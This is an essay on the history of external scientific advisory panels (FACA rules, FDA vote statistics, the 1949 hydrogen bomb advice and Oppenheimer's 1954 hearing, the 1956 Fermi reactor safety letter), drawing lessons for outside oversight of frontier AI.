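# What the history of external scientific advisory panels implies for overseeing frontier AI

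## What advisory panels do and how their influence can be judged

An advisory panel is a group of outside experts who advise a government or company but do not make the decision. The United States government reported 1,021 such committees in the 2023 fiscal year, 264 of them in the Department of Health and Human Services (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024, *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*). Governments and AI companies now also appoint panels to advise on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents built on them (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision).

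Outsiders might advise on whether to train a frontier model, whether the company's own staff may use it before release, whether and to whom to release it, and what to do after an incident. The company developing the model makes most of these decisions. Governments set the legal limits and decide what they will buy and use. One of the risks at issue is loss of control, when people cannot reliably direct, limit or stop an AI system.

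### Why decision makers want outsiders

The head of a large organisation already employs experts, who usually supply more information than anyone at the top can read. The physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel thought outsiders were useful mainly as analysts and critics. Their book *Advice and Dissent* (1974) studies American controversies over technology, and its chapter *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors* explains how information gets lost as it moves up a bureaucracy.

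A report passes through several layers of officials before it reaches the top. Each of them can delete something, and few have anything worthwhile to add. Someone occasionally falsifies the conclusions, but information is filtered even when everyone means well, because subordinates also draw up the options from which the leader chooses. The problem gets worse as an agency ages, because after a few years it has past decisions to defend and powerful allies to keep, and both limit what its staff will put in writing. A leader who wants a candid answer therefore has to ask people whose own positions are secure enough that they need not worry how it is received. Primack and von Hippel also describe an informal network of a few hundred scientists who sat on several committees at once and carried news from laboratories, or from the lowest levels of government, straight to senior officials.

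Committees also lose information. The officials they advise seldom have time to follow a technical dispute, so members feel pressure to present a united front. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard dean and veteran adviser, thought the greatest hazard was "not conflict but platitudinous consensus". Henry Kissinger, while still a professor, called committees "consumers and sometimes sterilizers of ideas, rarely creators of them". Primack and von Hippel's example is a National Academy of Sciences committee on pesticides and wildlife. Its reports could include only what every member approved, and a number of members had close ties to the Department of Agriculture or to pesticide makers. The committee gave two pages to wildlife losses from farm pest control, at a time when farmers were using an estimated 3 billion pounds of pesticide preparations a year. Committees can resist the pressure toward bland consensus.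 A White House panel reached conclusions much closer to those of the biologist Rachel Carson, although it took up pesticides only after she had drawn public attention to them with *Silent Spring* in 1962.

### The terms on which a panel works

A panel's access consists of the documents, data and, for AI, models it may examine, and the staff it may question. Department of Agriculture staff spoke to the White House pesticide panel but refused to discuss the merits or drawbacks of individual pesticides.

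Clearance is official permission to see classified information, and the government can withdraw it. Officials can also use secrecy rules against critics. Aidinoff and Kaiser's *We've Been Here Before* recounts how American officials in the early Cold War used nuclear classification to silence critics and often denied information to their lawyers.

A panel is independent when the body it advises does not control its members' appointment, pay or dismissal, the questions it studies, or what it publishes. The federal vaccine advisers had no protection against dismissal. On June 9, 2025, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 and appointed others (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, *Court order presses pause on new ACIP committee*, 2026).

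A panel is captured when its membership or incentives make it serve the interest it should be checking. In July 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, asked a panel about easing restrictions on several peptides, unapproved drugs popular with Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s followers. The panel's members included experts who promote the drugs (Perrone, 2026, *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*). The panel recommended wider use of four peptides despite a lack of substantive evidence that they work or are safe (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). The vote was narrow, which suggests that the panel was not made up only of promoters.

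Legitimation is the use of a panel's name or existence to defend a decision that the panel did not shape or did not support. Primack and von Hippel quote Myron Tribus, a former assistant secretary of commerce, who valued the National Academy of Sciences as protection because, with its backing, nobody in Congress could complain that the department had failed to consult the right people. An official gets that protection whether or not the academy has changed anyone's mind.

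### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

Congress wrote some of these conditions into law in 1972. Committees had multiplied, and a House inquiry had concluded two years earlier that the government needed a common policy for creating and running them. Senators also feared that committee members could sway officials against the public interest without the public seeing it.

The current law, *Federal Advisory Committees* (2022) in the U.S. Code, covers any group that the president or a federal agency sets up or uses to obtain advice, unless all the members are federal employees. The membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented", with safeguards against improper influence from the appointing official or any special interest. A committee cannot meet until it has filed a charter that states its purpose, its costs and the official it reports to. Most committees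 lapse after two years unless renewed. Meetings are open to the public, with advance notice and detailed minutes. The president or an agency head may close a meeting on certain legal grounds, giving written reasons, and the committee must then issue a summary of its work at least once a year.

The government keeps much of the control over these panels. A federal officer must call or approve each meeting and attend it, and may adjourn it. For panels that advise agencies, the officer also approves the agenda. Within a year of a public report from a presidential committee, the president or a delegate must send Congress either proposals for action or reasons for inaction. This is a formal trigger, a rule that obliges someone to act or reply when a panel says something. The act does not require agencies to reply to the panels that advise them.

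The act does not apply to committees that advise the Central Intelligence Agency or the Federal Reserve, and the Director of National Intelligence can exempt a committee on national security grounds. Committees of the National Academy of Sciences follow separate rules, which bar agencies from managing them. The act also excludes subcommittees that report only to a parent committee and groups that the executive branch does not manage or control. It does not cover a panel that an AI company appoints for its own use, because that panel advises no federal official.

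Even a committee under the act can do most of its work in private. *Public advocates, private advisors* (2024), a study by Rice University researchers, examines the president's council of science advisers, which drafts its reports in working groups that the open-meeting rules do not cover. All 46 council meetings scheduled under President Obama included a closed portion. The researchers think this privacy gives members more autonomy and makes debate franker, so more openness could reduce both.

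Medical groups challenged the vaccine panel in court under the balance rule. A federal judge, Brian Murphy, found a strong likelihood that they would win on the claim that Kennedy's new panel was not fairly balanced. Only 6 of its 15 members appeared to have meaningful experience with vaccines. Murphy blocked the appointments, which left the government without a panel for the time being. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a government lawyer told an appeals court that the panel could no longer meet, because the judge might block any replacements too. An order in the same case, *American Academy of Pediatrics et al. v. Kennedy et al* (Murphy, 2026), cites a Supreme Court opinion that another health panel "ceased to be an advisory committee" once Congress empowered it to issue binding recommendations.

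### Why influence is hard to prove

A panel has influence when a decision changes and probably would not have changed without the panel's advice. Showing this requires knowing roughly what the decision maker would otherwise have done, and the evidence is often missing. For example, most reports of the president's science committee of the 1950s and 1960s dealt with military matters and were still secret when Primack and von Hippel wrote.

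Officials also tend to pick advisers who share their politics, because they rely on an adviser's political judgement as well as the science. In 1971 Anne Cahn found that, with very few exceptions, the presidential advisers on missile defence who supported deployment also advised the Pentagon, and the only Pentagon advisers who opposed it also advised the president. When such a panel agrees with the official who chose it, an outsider cannot tell who persuaded whom.

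Some decisions also have many causes. Primack and von Hippel say the 1963 White House pesticide report began to turn federal policy away from mass spraying. But Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* came out before the report, and campaigners needed roughly another decade to curb the commercial misuse of long-lasting pesticides.

Primack and von Hippel found that in every controversy they studied, officials had ignored much of the most important technical advice or misrepresented it in public, and that scientists who argued publicly affected the outcome more than confidential advisers did. However, they chose issues that were already being debated nationally. Advice that officials quietly accepted would seldom have led to such a debate, so their sample probably overrepresents failures.

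### Counting votes at the drug regulator

How often an agency follows a panel's advice can be counted when the panel votes on a yes-or-no question that the agency must then decide. The FDA's panels hold such votes, mostly in public. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019), published in the health policy journal *Milbank Quarterly*, covers all 376 panel meetings with a vote from 2008 to 2015. The agency's final action went against the panel 22 percent of the time, and in three quarters of those cases the agency was stricter than its advisers. The agency disagreed more often when the panel was divided and when the question concerned a product's safety. The researchers found no link between these disagreements and media coverage, statements from public speakers or members' conflicts of interest.

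Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, did a similar count for prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. By November 2022 the agency had acted in line with 262 of 298 votes, or 88 percent. On direction their result looks like the reverse of the earlier one, since most departures were approvals after a negative vote. Much of the difference comes from when the counting stops, as their figures for first approvals of new drugs show:

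| Counted at | Approved after a yes vote | Not approved after a no vote | Agency stricter than panel | Agency more lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year after the vote | 127 of 149 | 58 of 66 | 22 cases | 8 cases |
| November 2022 | 142 of 147 | 40 of 60 | 5 cases | 20 cases |

The second row leaves out eight votes that a later vote replaced. After one year, the agency had been stricter than the panel in 22 of the 30 cases where they differed. The proportion was similar in the Milbank study, which also stopped at one year. Over a longer period, many of the rejected drugs won approval, in some cases probably on new evidence. The median wait for approval was 74 days after a yes vote and 700 days after a no vote. The agency usually did not call the panel back before approving a drug.

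Newer counts give similar rates until 2025. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* puts agreement at 85.2 percent over 88 meetings. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reports that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies found the agency went against 16 percent of votes from 2020 to 2024 and three of seven in 2025, though seven votes are too few to establish a trend. There is stronger evidence that panels are meeting less often. Daval and colleagues counted 50 meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said of panels on individual drugs, "I don't think they're needed". According to McKenzie's *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial*, the next drug panel met after a gap of nine months.

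Chance would account for part of an agreement rate of 86 or 88 percent. Leaving out ties, the panels voted yes on 69 percent of new drugs, and within a year the agency had approved 63 percent. If both had decided at random at those rates, they would have agreed about 55 percent of the time. Persuasion may explain some of the remaining agreement, but the panels and the agency also look at much the same trial results. Daval and colleagues note that advisers may simply predict what the agency was going to do, or that the agency may organise the panel to favour the answer it wants. About half the voting members from 2017 to 2021 were temporary. Their recommendations matched the agency's action 87.5 percent of the time, against 80.7 percent for permanent members, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

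The agency also chooses which drugs go to a panel. Daval and colleagues cite an earlier finding that panels had reviewed over half of the drugs newly approved in 2010 but only 6 percent of those approved in 2021. A review of the research, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, describes the agency's use of panels as strategic, saying that it uses them to gain public legitimacy and avoids reconvening them before a controversial reversal. The figures are consistent with that interpretation, but they are equally consistent with an agency trying to save time and money.

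### Five questions for comparing panels

Panels on weapons or AI rarely leave a tally of votes, so one has to judge them case by case. The same five questions apply to each:

1. What decision was pending? A panel that reports after the choice is made can only defend it or criticise it.
2. What did the panel see? Advisers who receive only a summary depend on the same filter as the leader they advise.
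3. Who appointed the members, and who could dismiss them?
4. Could the panel publish? If not, the decision maker controls what everyone else learns about the advice, including whether there was any.
5. What followed? A record of what the decision maker intended beforehand is the most useful evidence, because a change of course says more than agreement does.

### From weapons programmes to AI companies

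Much of the longest record of high-level science advice comes from American nuclear and defence programmes, and how much of it applies to private AI companies is debatable. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, sets out the main differences. Military uses dominated the governance of nuclear technology, while commercial uses have driven AI. Nuclear programmes depend on things that inspectors can track, such as fissile material, test explosions and missiles. AI development produces code and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which are much harder to control. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 also gave the US government ownership of all fissionable material, so its nuclear advisers were advising the technology's owner, whereas a government that receives advice on AI may first have to compel a company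 to act.

On the other side, Vermeer points out that both technologies have civilian and military uses, demand a very high level of expertise, and are regarded by some people as a threat to humanity's survival. Aidinoff and Kaiser accept that no precedent fits perfectly and recommend using several, because the mismatches also help to clarify the options. They compare nuclear secrecy with the regulation of genetic engineering. In 1976 Cambridge, Massachusetts, created a review board that met in public twice a week and heard Harvard and MIT researchers explain their plans. The researchers faced a complete ban if the board failed to agree on acceptable rules, and the city's final ordinance was stricter than the federal guidelines. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, a shorter version of the argument in Issues in Science and Technology, concludes that voluntary pauses by researchers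 have rarely, if ever, been enough.

The objections apply more strongly to borrowing nuclear methods of control, such as inspections of material, than to comparing how organisations treat advice. Primack and von Hippel's filter requires a hierarchy, subordinates who prepare the options, and commitments that are awkward to reopen, and a company with a release date has all of these. The comparison is weaker on accountability outside the panel. A federal agency that overrules its advisers still has to answer to Congress and, since 1972, to follow a law on how it runs its committees. A company that sets up a panel voluntarily can usually close it without explaining itself to anyone but its own board.

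## The hydrogen bomb advice of 1949 and Oppenheimer's clearance

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The American government considered responding by developing a hydrogen bomb, a weapon that might release a thousand times as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb. Its official scientific advisers recommended against building one. President Truman overruled them three months later, and in 1954 the government used their advice as evidence against J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had chaired their panel.

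### The committee and its question

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put American nuclear work under the Atomic Energy Commission, which had five civilian members, and created a panel of outside scientists to advise it, the General Advisory Committee. The president appointed the committee's nine members for terms of up to six years. One was Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, which designed the first atomic bombs. He served with the physicists Enrico Fermi, Isidor Rabi and Lee DuBridge, the chemists Glenn Seaborg and James Conant (who was also president of Harvard), the metallurgist Cyril Smith, the engineer Hartley Rowe, and Oliver Buckley, the director of Bell Laboratories.

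Because the law created the committee, the commission could not abolish it, but the government controlled reappointments and the members' clearances. In 1947 the commission had reviewed Oppenheimer's file, which recorded his left-wing past, and cleared him. Lewis Strauss, who later turned against him, was then a commissioner.

The commission's request in October 1949 went well beyond physics, asking whether the country would use the "Super", as insiders called the hydrogen bomb, and what its military value would be compared with ordinary atomic (fission) bombs. *Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1969), the commission's official history, describes the meeting session by session. On Friday, October 28, the members questioned George Kennan, the State Department's expert on the Soviet Union, and heard two physicists, Hans Bethe and Robert Serber. On Saturday they met the commissioners, the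 heads of two military bodies that dealt with atomic weapons, and General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who thought the Super's main advantage would be psychological. That afternoon they questioned the commission's intelligence staff.

Few panels have had better access, but this committee had very little time. It finished on Sunday, although the commission's general manager doubted that anyone could settle such questions in a weekend and proposed a panel that would meet for several weeks.

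Several members changed their minds. On October 21 Oppenheimer had written to Conant that it would be folly to oppose exploring the weapon. On Saturday Fermi still thought the country had to explore it, and Rabi expected the work to go ahead. Conant flatly opposed it on moral grounds. By Sunday all eight members present opposed an all-out effort. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), a history of the scientists' debate, cites several participants who credited Conant with leading the opposition. Seaborg, who was in Sweden, had written that he could not conclude that the country should hold back. It is unclear whether Oppenheimer raised this letter at the meeting.

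### The report of October 30, 1949

The General Advisory Committee (1949) sent the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, a report in three parts with two annexes. In the first part, the members asked for more nuclear weapons work, including urgent studies of how to produce more fissionable material, greater effort on atomic weapons for battlefield use, and a new source of neutrons for making nuclear materials. They also strongly favoured the "booster", a fission bomb that burns a little fusion fuel to increase its yield. Herbert York, a physicist and the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, cited these passages in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) as evidence that the committee opposed neither nuclear weapons nor fusion research in general.

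The second part covers the physics. A fission bomb would heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused and released energy. Deuterium is hard to ignite, so tritium, a rarer form of hydrogen, would almost certainly have to burn first to set it off. Building the weapon would require making the tritium, improving the theory, engineering a design and testing whether the mixture ignited. Only a full test could show whether a design worked, and many tests might be necessary. Even so, the members thought a determined effort had "a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years".

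Once the ignition problem was solved, a designer could make the bomb larger by adding cheap deuterium. The area destroyed grows roughly as the two-thirds power of the energy, so a thousand times the energy destroys about a hundred times the area. The committee could not say whether the Super would destroy more area per dollar than fission bombs. DuBridge attempted a calculation in December, which Galison and Bernstein reproduce. He estimated that about 30 fission bombs could do as much damage as one Super to any realistic target, and that each Super would use as much material and reactor time as eight fission bombs. After allowing for other costs, he put the Super at two to three times cheaper per unit of area destroyed.

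Before the end of the second part, the members made a moral judgment, writing that using the weapon would carry "the policy of exterminating civilian populations" much further than the atomic bomb. Their reasons were technical. A bomb this large could not be confined to military targets, and they saw no chance that smaller versions would be an economical alternative to fission bombs.

The committee told the government that the hydrogen bomb project would probably succeed. That is good evidence against critics' later accusation that it had disguised a moral objection as technical pessimism, because a panel trying to stop the project on technical grounds would be unlikely to give such a favorable estimate.

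In the third part, the members all hoped to avoid the weapon's development, were reluctant to see the United States start it, and thought an all-out effort would be wrong "at the present moment". They disagreed about how binding a commitment not to build it should be. They also asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement of policy. The statement could name deuterium as the main source of energy and describe the scale of the destruction, but leave out the ignition mechanism and the role of tritium.

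Conant, Rowe, Smith, DuBridge, Buckley and Oppenheimer signed the majority annex, which recommended that the country never produce a Super. They believed that the danger to humanity would "wholly outweigh" any military advantage, and that the bomb might become a weapon of genocide. They thought it uncertain that the Soviet Union would have one within a decade, and believed American atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation if the Soviets used one. They also argued that the United States could set an example of limiting war by holding back.

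Fermi and Rabi used stronger moral language, calling the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but made a more conditional proposal. Under it, the United States would renounce the weapon and invite other countries to pledge the same. The pledge would not need inspectors at first, because existing instruments would very probably detect a test.

Much of this argument concerns military and political questions rather than physics or ethics. It addresses whether atomic bombs would suffice for retaliation and whether American restraint would influence Moscow. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, complained that the scientists had gone far beyond their competence. But the commission had asked them about the weapon's military worth and likely use.

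The report has other weaknesses. Galison and Bernstein note that neither the majority nor Fermi and Rabi responded to the other's argument in their annexes. If renunciation was safe whatever the Soviet Union did, as the majority held, Fermi and Rabi's condition was unnecessary. The members also did not explain why they had supported slow work on the Super since 1947 and now opposed it.

### From the commission to the president

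The commissioners also disagreed. Their memorandum to Truman of November 9, *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949), accepted the committee's estimate of the odds and added that the Soviet Union could probably build the weapon in about the same time. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and the physicist Henry Smyth recommended against development "at this time". Gordon Dean and Strauss wanted to approach the Soviet Union secretly about arms control and, if that failed, to develop the bomb with the military's agreement. The commission attached the committee's report, so the advice reached the White House unaltered.

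Supporters of the bomb had made their case first. On October 5, Strauss had called for a "quantum jump" in weapons and taken the idea to an aide of Truman's, who found that the president seemed to know nothing about the Super. Truman was immediately interested and wanted the question brought to him quickly. A few days later the physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez, encouraged by Edward Teller, the weapon's most persistent advocate, flew to Washington to promote it to the commission, the Pentagon and McMahon. Rabi later complained that these scientists had broken the rules by lobbying. Galison and Bernstein defend them by arguing that Oppenheimer lobbied too, and that he already had an official channel.

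McMahon sent Truman a 5,000-word letter arguing against the committee's advice. He saw no moral difference between one Super that scorched 1,000 square miles and 143 fission bombs that did the same. The Joint Chiefs wrote that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon and the United States not to. In January they sent a longer reply to the committee, rejecting a crash programme but wanting to find out at once whether the bomb was feasible. Truman thought the reply made a lot of sense.

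The committee had reviewed its position in December, and no member wished to change it. It had no chance to answer the Joint Chiefs before the decision. Lilienthal tried to send Oppenheimer the Joint Chiefs' paper, but was told on January 23 that Truman considered it confidential advice to the president. Hewlett and Duncan conclude that this effectively removed the committee from the argument.

Its support inside the government was also shrinking. Truman had given the question to Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson, who met only twice as a group. When Congress's Joint Committee questioned the commissioners on January 27, Smyth and Pike would not say whether they still opposed the bomb. On January 31 Lilienthal, Acheson and Johnson recommended going ahead at least as far as a test, although Lilienthal still had objections. Truman saw them for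 about seven minutes, said that the excitement in Congress and the press left him no choice, and announced the decision that day. He then learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had spied for the Soviet Union. In March he secretly ordered preparations for production.

The committee failed to change the decision on the Super, though it may have delayed it. Lilienthal told Acheson that if the commission had backed the Super in November, nobody would have considered the larger issues. Galison and Bernstein think the outcome was virtually inevitable, given Truman's inclinations and the pressure on him. Production of fissionable material later rose substantially, as the committee had requested, but Truman had already approved an expansion on October 19, before the committee met.

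### Who gained from secrecy

The committee wanted a public debate, and the commissioners told Truman that public discussion was inescapable and desirable, but he preferred to decide without one. After a senator mentioned the hydrogen bomb on television and the *Washington Post* picked up the story, Truman barred government employees and scientific advisers from discussing it in public. The order did not cover members of Congress or private citizens. In January the financier Bernard Baruch, the chemist Harold Urey and some senators publicly called for the bomb, while the official advisers who opposed it stayed silent.

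Secrecy was also uneven within the government. Smyth and John Manley, the committee's secretary, complained that the military had full access to the commission's technical information but gave almost no estimates of the weapon's military value in return. The Joint Chiefs could therefore criticise the committee's reasoning in detail without opening their own to similar criticism.

Secrecy most helped people who already had access to Congress or the president. But some opponents of the bomb wanted it too. Bethe feared that a public controversy would push the Soviet Union into a race, and the physicist Leo Szilard thought the public was not ready to judge.

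Many of those on the losing side believed an open debate might have saved their case. The polls that Galison and Bernstein cite only partly support this. Around the time of the decision, 73 percent of Americans backed the bomb and 18 percent did not. About half also wanted to try for an agreement with the Soviet Union first, and by March 68 percent did. An open debate might have helped those who wanted to negotiate before building, but the public showed little support for giving up the bomb unconditionally.

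When Lilienthal told the committee about the decision and the continuing ban on public comment, some members thought they should resign. He urged them not to leave so soon that it would look like a protest, and they stayed. Staying kept their access, but it also let their opponents later accuse them of obstructing the programme from within.

### The advice in hindsight

The committee was right to worry about the design it reviewed. In 1950 Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam calculated that the fusion reaction would probably die out, and estimates of the tritium required kept rising. Early in 1951 Ulam and Teller solved the problem by using X-rays from a fission bomb to compress the fusion fuel to a very high density instead of merely heating it. Oppenheimer called the idea "technically sweet" and supported it. On November 1, 1952, the United States tested a device called Mike, which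 released as much energy as 10 million tons of TNT. The committee's five-year estimate had proved correct, although nobody had described the successful design to it in 1949.

Mike was the size of a house, and the United States did not test a superbomb that an aircraft could carry until March 1954. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb with some fusion fuel in August 1953, but it was much less powerful than Mike and worked differently. The Soviets tested their first true superbomb in November 1955, 20 months after the American test of March 1954.

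York used these dates to estimate what would have happened if Truman had followed the advice. He assumed that the Soviet Union would have ignored the American example, and that its 1953 test would have set off a large American programme:

| Case | First American superbomb test | First Soviet superbomb test |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable alternative | Late 1955 or early 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
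| York's worst plausible alternative | Late 1955 or early 1956 | November 1955 |

York thought the Soviet hydrogen bomb would probably have come later without the American Mike test, which showed Soviet scientists that a much better design existed and may have given them clues through its fallout. Even in the worst case, he argued, the United States would have been safe. It had a large stock of fission bombs and could build a 500-kiloton one, which would have been at least roughly as powerful as the 1953 Soviet device. A country also needs several years to get from a first test to a large stockpile, and the United States had more production capacity. York weighed this small risk against the chance, which he put at well below even, that Eisenhower and Khrushchev might later have agreed to do without superbombs. York had run a laboratory set up to speed work on the hydrogen bomb, so he had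 no obvious professional reason to defend its opponents.

York's case is weakest on the American timetable. Teller and Ulam made their discovery during calculations for a 1951 test that was a response to the Soviet bomb. Without that work, the discovery might have taken longer than York allowed, although he pointed out that booster research would have continued and computers were improving fast.

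The majority's hope of setting an example looks even weaker. York himself reports that both countries started high-priority programmes in late 1949 or early 1950. Acheson had asked how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example, and the committee had no good answer. The Soviet Union built the weapon in six years, though the majority had doubted that it would do so within ten. York's argument supports the more modest claim that the United States could probably have waited without much danger, which is closer to what Smyth, Fermi and Rabi proposed than to the majority annex.

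### The hearing of 1954

The dispute turned into a campaign against the people who had given the advice. In 1952 Urey and the chemists Kenneth Pitzer and Wendell Latimer wrote to Truman urging him not to reappoint Oppenheimer. Pitzer claimed that Oppenheimer had "dragged the brakes" on the bomb. Teller told the FBI that he hoped to see Oppenheimer off the committee, but did not accuse him of disloyalty. An aide to McMahon advised checking whether possible replacements were on Oppenheimer's "team" or the one that wanted to build hydrogen bombs. Truman let the terms of Oppenheimer, Conant and DuBridge run out that summer.

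Oppenheimer remained a consultant and kept his clearance. Strauss became chairman of the commission in July 1953 and sent for Oppenheimer's security files soon after the Soviet test in August. In November the same aide, William Borden, accused him of being a Soviet spy, partly because he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. The government suspended Oppenheimer's clearance in December.

Most of the formal charges against Oppenheimer concerned Communist friends and relatives, but the last concerned the hydrogen bomb. It accused him, among other things, of having the committee's report shown to senior staff at Los Alamos to turn them against the project. According to Hewlett and Duncan, the commission's own general manager had asked Manley to show it to them.

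According to Galison and Bernstein, all eight witnesses who testified against Oppenheimer at the 1954 hearing had supported the hydrogen bomb in 1949, but so had five who spoke in his favour. Teller did him perhaps the most damage by saying that he would like to see the country's vital interests in hands that he "understood better, and therefore trust[ed] more". Vannevar Bush, who had led American military research during the war, objected that the hearing board appeared to be trying a man for expressing strong opinions.

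Two of the board's three members found Oppenheimer loyal but recommended against restoring his clearance, partly because of his conduct over the hydrogen bomb, including his lack of enthusiasm for it after Truman's decision. The commission then ruled against him four to one, with Smyth dissenting. The majority said Oppenheimer had been entitled to his opinion in 1949 and based its decision instead on his associations and what it called defects of character. He had admitted lying to wartime security officers about a friend who had suggested passing information to the Soviet Union.

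That admission gave the government a real security argument. But the commission had known most of this history when it cleared him in 1947, and the main change since then was the quarrel over weapons. The ruling also had little practical effect on security, because it came a day before his consulting contract was due to expire. Revoking clearance was a much more effective way to punish advice than dismissal, which removes an adviser from only one panel. The ruling barred Oppenheimer from secret work for any part of the government and left him with an official finding that he could not be trusted.

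Later advisers, including those on the presidential science committee of 1957, therefore knew that frank advice could be held against them years afterwards, even when an agency had asked for it. They might have drawn a lesson that Hewlett and Duncan describe, that by objecting on more than technical grounds, the 1949 committee's members had given up the protection technical advisers usually have. But an adviser who keeps to technical matters cannot tell a government that a workable weapon is a bad idea. Teller, who was on the other side, also suffered from the hearing, as many physicists shunned him for years.

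Oppenheimer died in 1967. On December 16, 2022, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm, whose department had inherited the commission's work, vacated the 1954 decision. She found that the process had been flawed and had broken the commission's own rules, and said that later evidence had further confirmed Oppenheimer's loyalty.

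## The reactor safety committee that was overruled and then written into law

In 1954, the year the Atomic Energy Commission ruled against Oppenheimer, a new Atomic Energy Act opened nuclear power to private companies and made the commission responsible for both promoting the industry and keeping it safe. The commission had only recently set up its own staff to study reactor hazards, so it relied heavily on a part-time panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The committee examined private companies' reactor designs for the commission, which issued the licenses. Some people now want a similar review of frontier AI models before release.

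### An untested design near Detroit

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a non-profit consortium of electric utilities and manufacturers, applied to build a reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan. The site was on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit and 30 from Toledo, according to the summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961). The company later named the reactor after Enrico Fermi, one of the hydrogen bomb advisers of 1949. It was a fast breeder, a type that makes new plutonium fuel as it runs. Its coolant was liquid sodium, which carries heat well but can burn or explode on contact with air or water.

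In *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1997), first published in 1984, two historians at the nuclear regulator reconstructed the dispute from the agency's files. The committee had good access to the company's engineers. From March 1955, a three-man subcommittee met them repeatedly and questioned them about possible accidents. Harvey Brooks, the Harvard adviser who worried about bland consensus, led the subcommittee.

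Much of the evidence the committee needed did not exist. The most relevant evidence came from a small experimental breeder reactor in Idaho, and it was worrying. In a stable reactor, the chain reaction slows down as the temperature rises, so the reactor partly regulates itself. In the Idaho reactor, the reaction sped up under certain conditions. On November 29, 1955, scientists were running a risky test on it when the operator misunderstood an order and began a slow shutdown instead of a fast one. Part of the core melted in an incident that lasted two seconds. Analysts later blamed fuel rods that had bent in the heat.

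### The letter of June 6, 1956

The committee met on June 3, and three days later its chairman, Rogers McCullough, wrote to the commission's general manager. The members knew of no facts or calculations showing that the reactor would be unsafe at Lagoona Beach. However, they found "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that it could run there without endangering the public. They wanted three things:

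- **An explanation of the Idaho instability**, and a demonstration that the Detroit design could not behave in the same way.
- **Evidence about a meltdown.** Melted fuel might fall together and restart the chain reaction, and nobody had shown that the containment building would survive the resulting release of energy.
- **Experience with a closer model.** The commission was designing a larger Idaho breeder, due to start in 1959. The committee wanted more emphasis on it and, if the containment questions stayed open, its conversion into a true prototype.

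The company hoped to start its reactor in 1959 or 1960. The committee doubted that the answers would come in time unless the commission expanded its research, and it could not promise that they would come in time even with that expansion.

Brooks told the commission's staff that the letter was a compromise. He was in an optimistic minority, about 95 percent confident that the experiments would settle the matter, while some colleagues were only 50 percent confident. In a separate letter, he argued that the lack of a prototype was the one serious safety objection to a licence. New technologies always brought surprises, he argued, many of them "matters of apparently trivial detail" that could still affect safety. A prototype would help reveal problems that nobody had thought to study.

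Brooks did not know whether the commission should let the company build. He thought the committee should take the most cautious view of the hazard and leave the commission to decide how much risk to accept.

### How the letter came out

Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, had led the move against Oppenheimer. On June 28, before the commission had decided on the permit, he told a House subcommittee that the company would break ground on August 8 and that he intended to be there. The next day Thomas Murray, the commissioner who most often opposed Strauss, read the letter's conclusions to the same subcommittee to support a request for more research money. Murray also told Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, about them. Anderson later recalled that Murray expected the commission to ignore the danger.

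Anderson demanded the letter. The commissioners sent it on July 13 but asked him to keep it "administratively confidential", so he returned it. They also refused to give it to the governor of Michigan. They argued that advisers would be less useful if their reports became public while a decision was pending. Harold Price, who ran the licensing staff, added that the letter would mislead anyone who had not followed the discussions around it. He said his staff and the committee usually argued until both were satisfied.

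Price had a point, because the letter was one step in a negotiation. But he had already given the company a copy in mid-June. When the commissioners learned this in October, they published the letter and admitted that asking for confidentiality had been a mistake. The company had the letter for almost four months before the people living near the site could read it.

### The permit

On August 1 the commissioners voted three to one to allow construction. Harold Vance, who voted in favour, acknowledged that they would not ordinarily issue a permit before they were satisfied that the reactor was safe. He thought the problems would very probably be solved, and that waiting could delay an important programme. Murray asked McCullough whether the committee had changed its view, was told it had not, and voted no. The other three chose not to mention the split in the press release.

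It is debatable whether the commission overruled the committee. The letter was about operating the reactor, for which the company would need a second licence. In July the company had also promised many of the tests the committee wanted, and the commission's staff planned to expand their own research. McCullough wrote to his colleagues a week after the vote that the commission had "not gone against the advice of the Committee", and called the result a happy solution for the time being.

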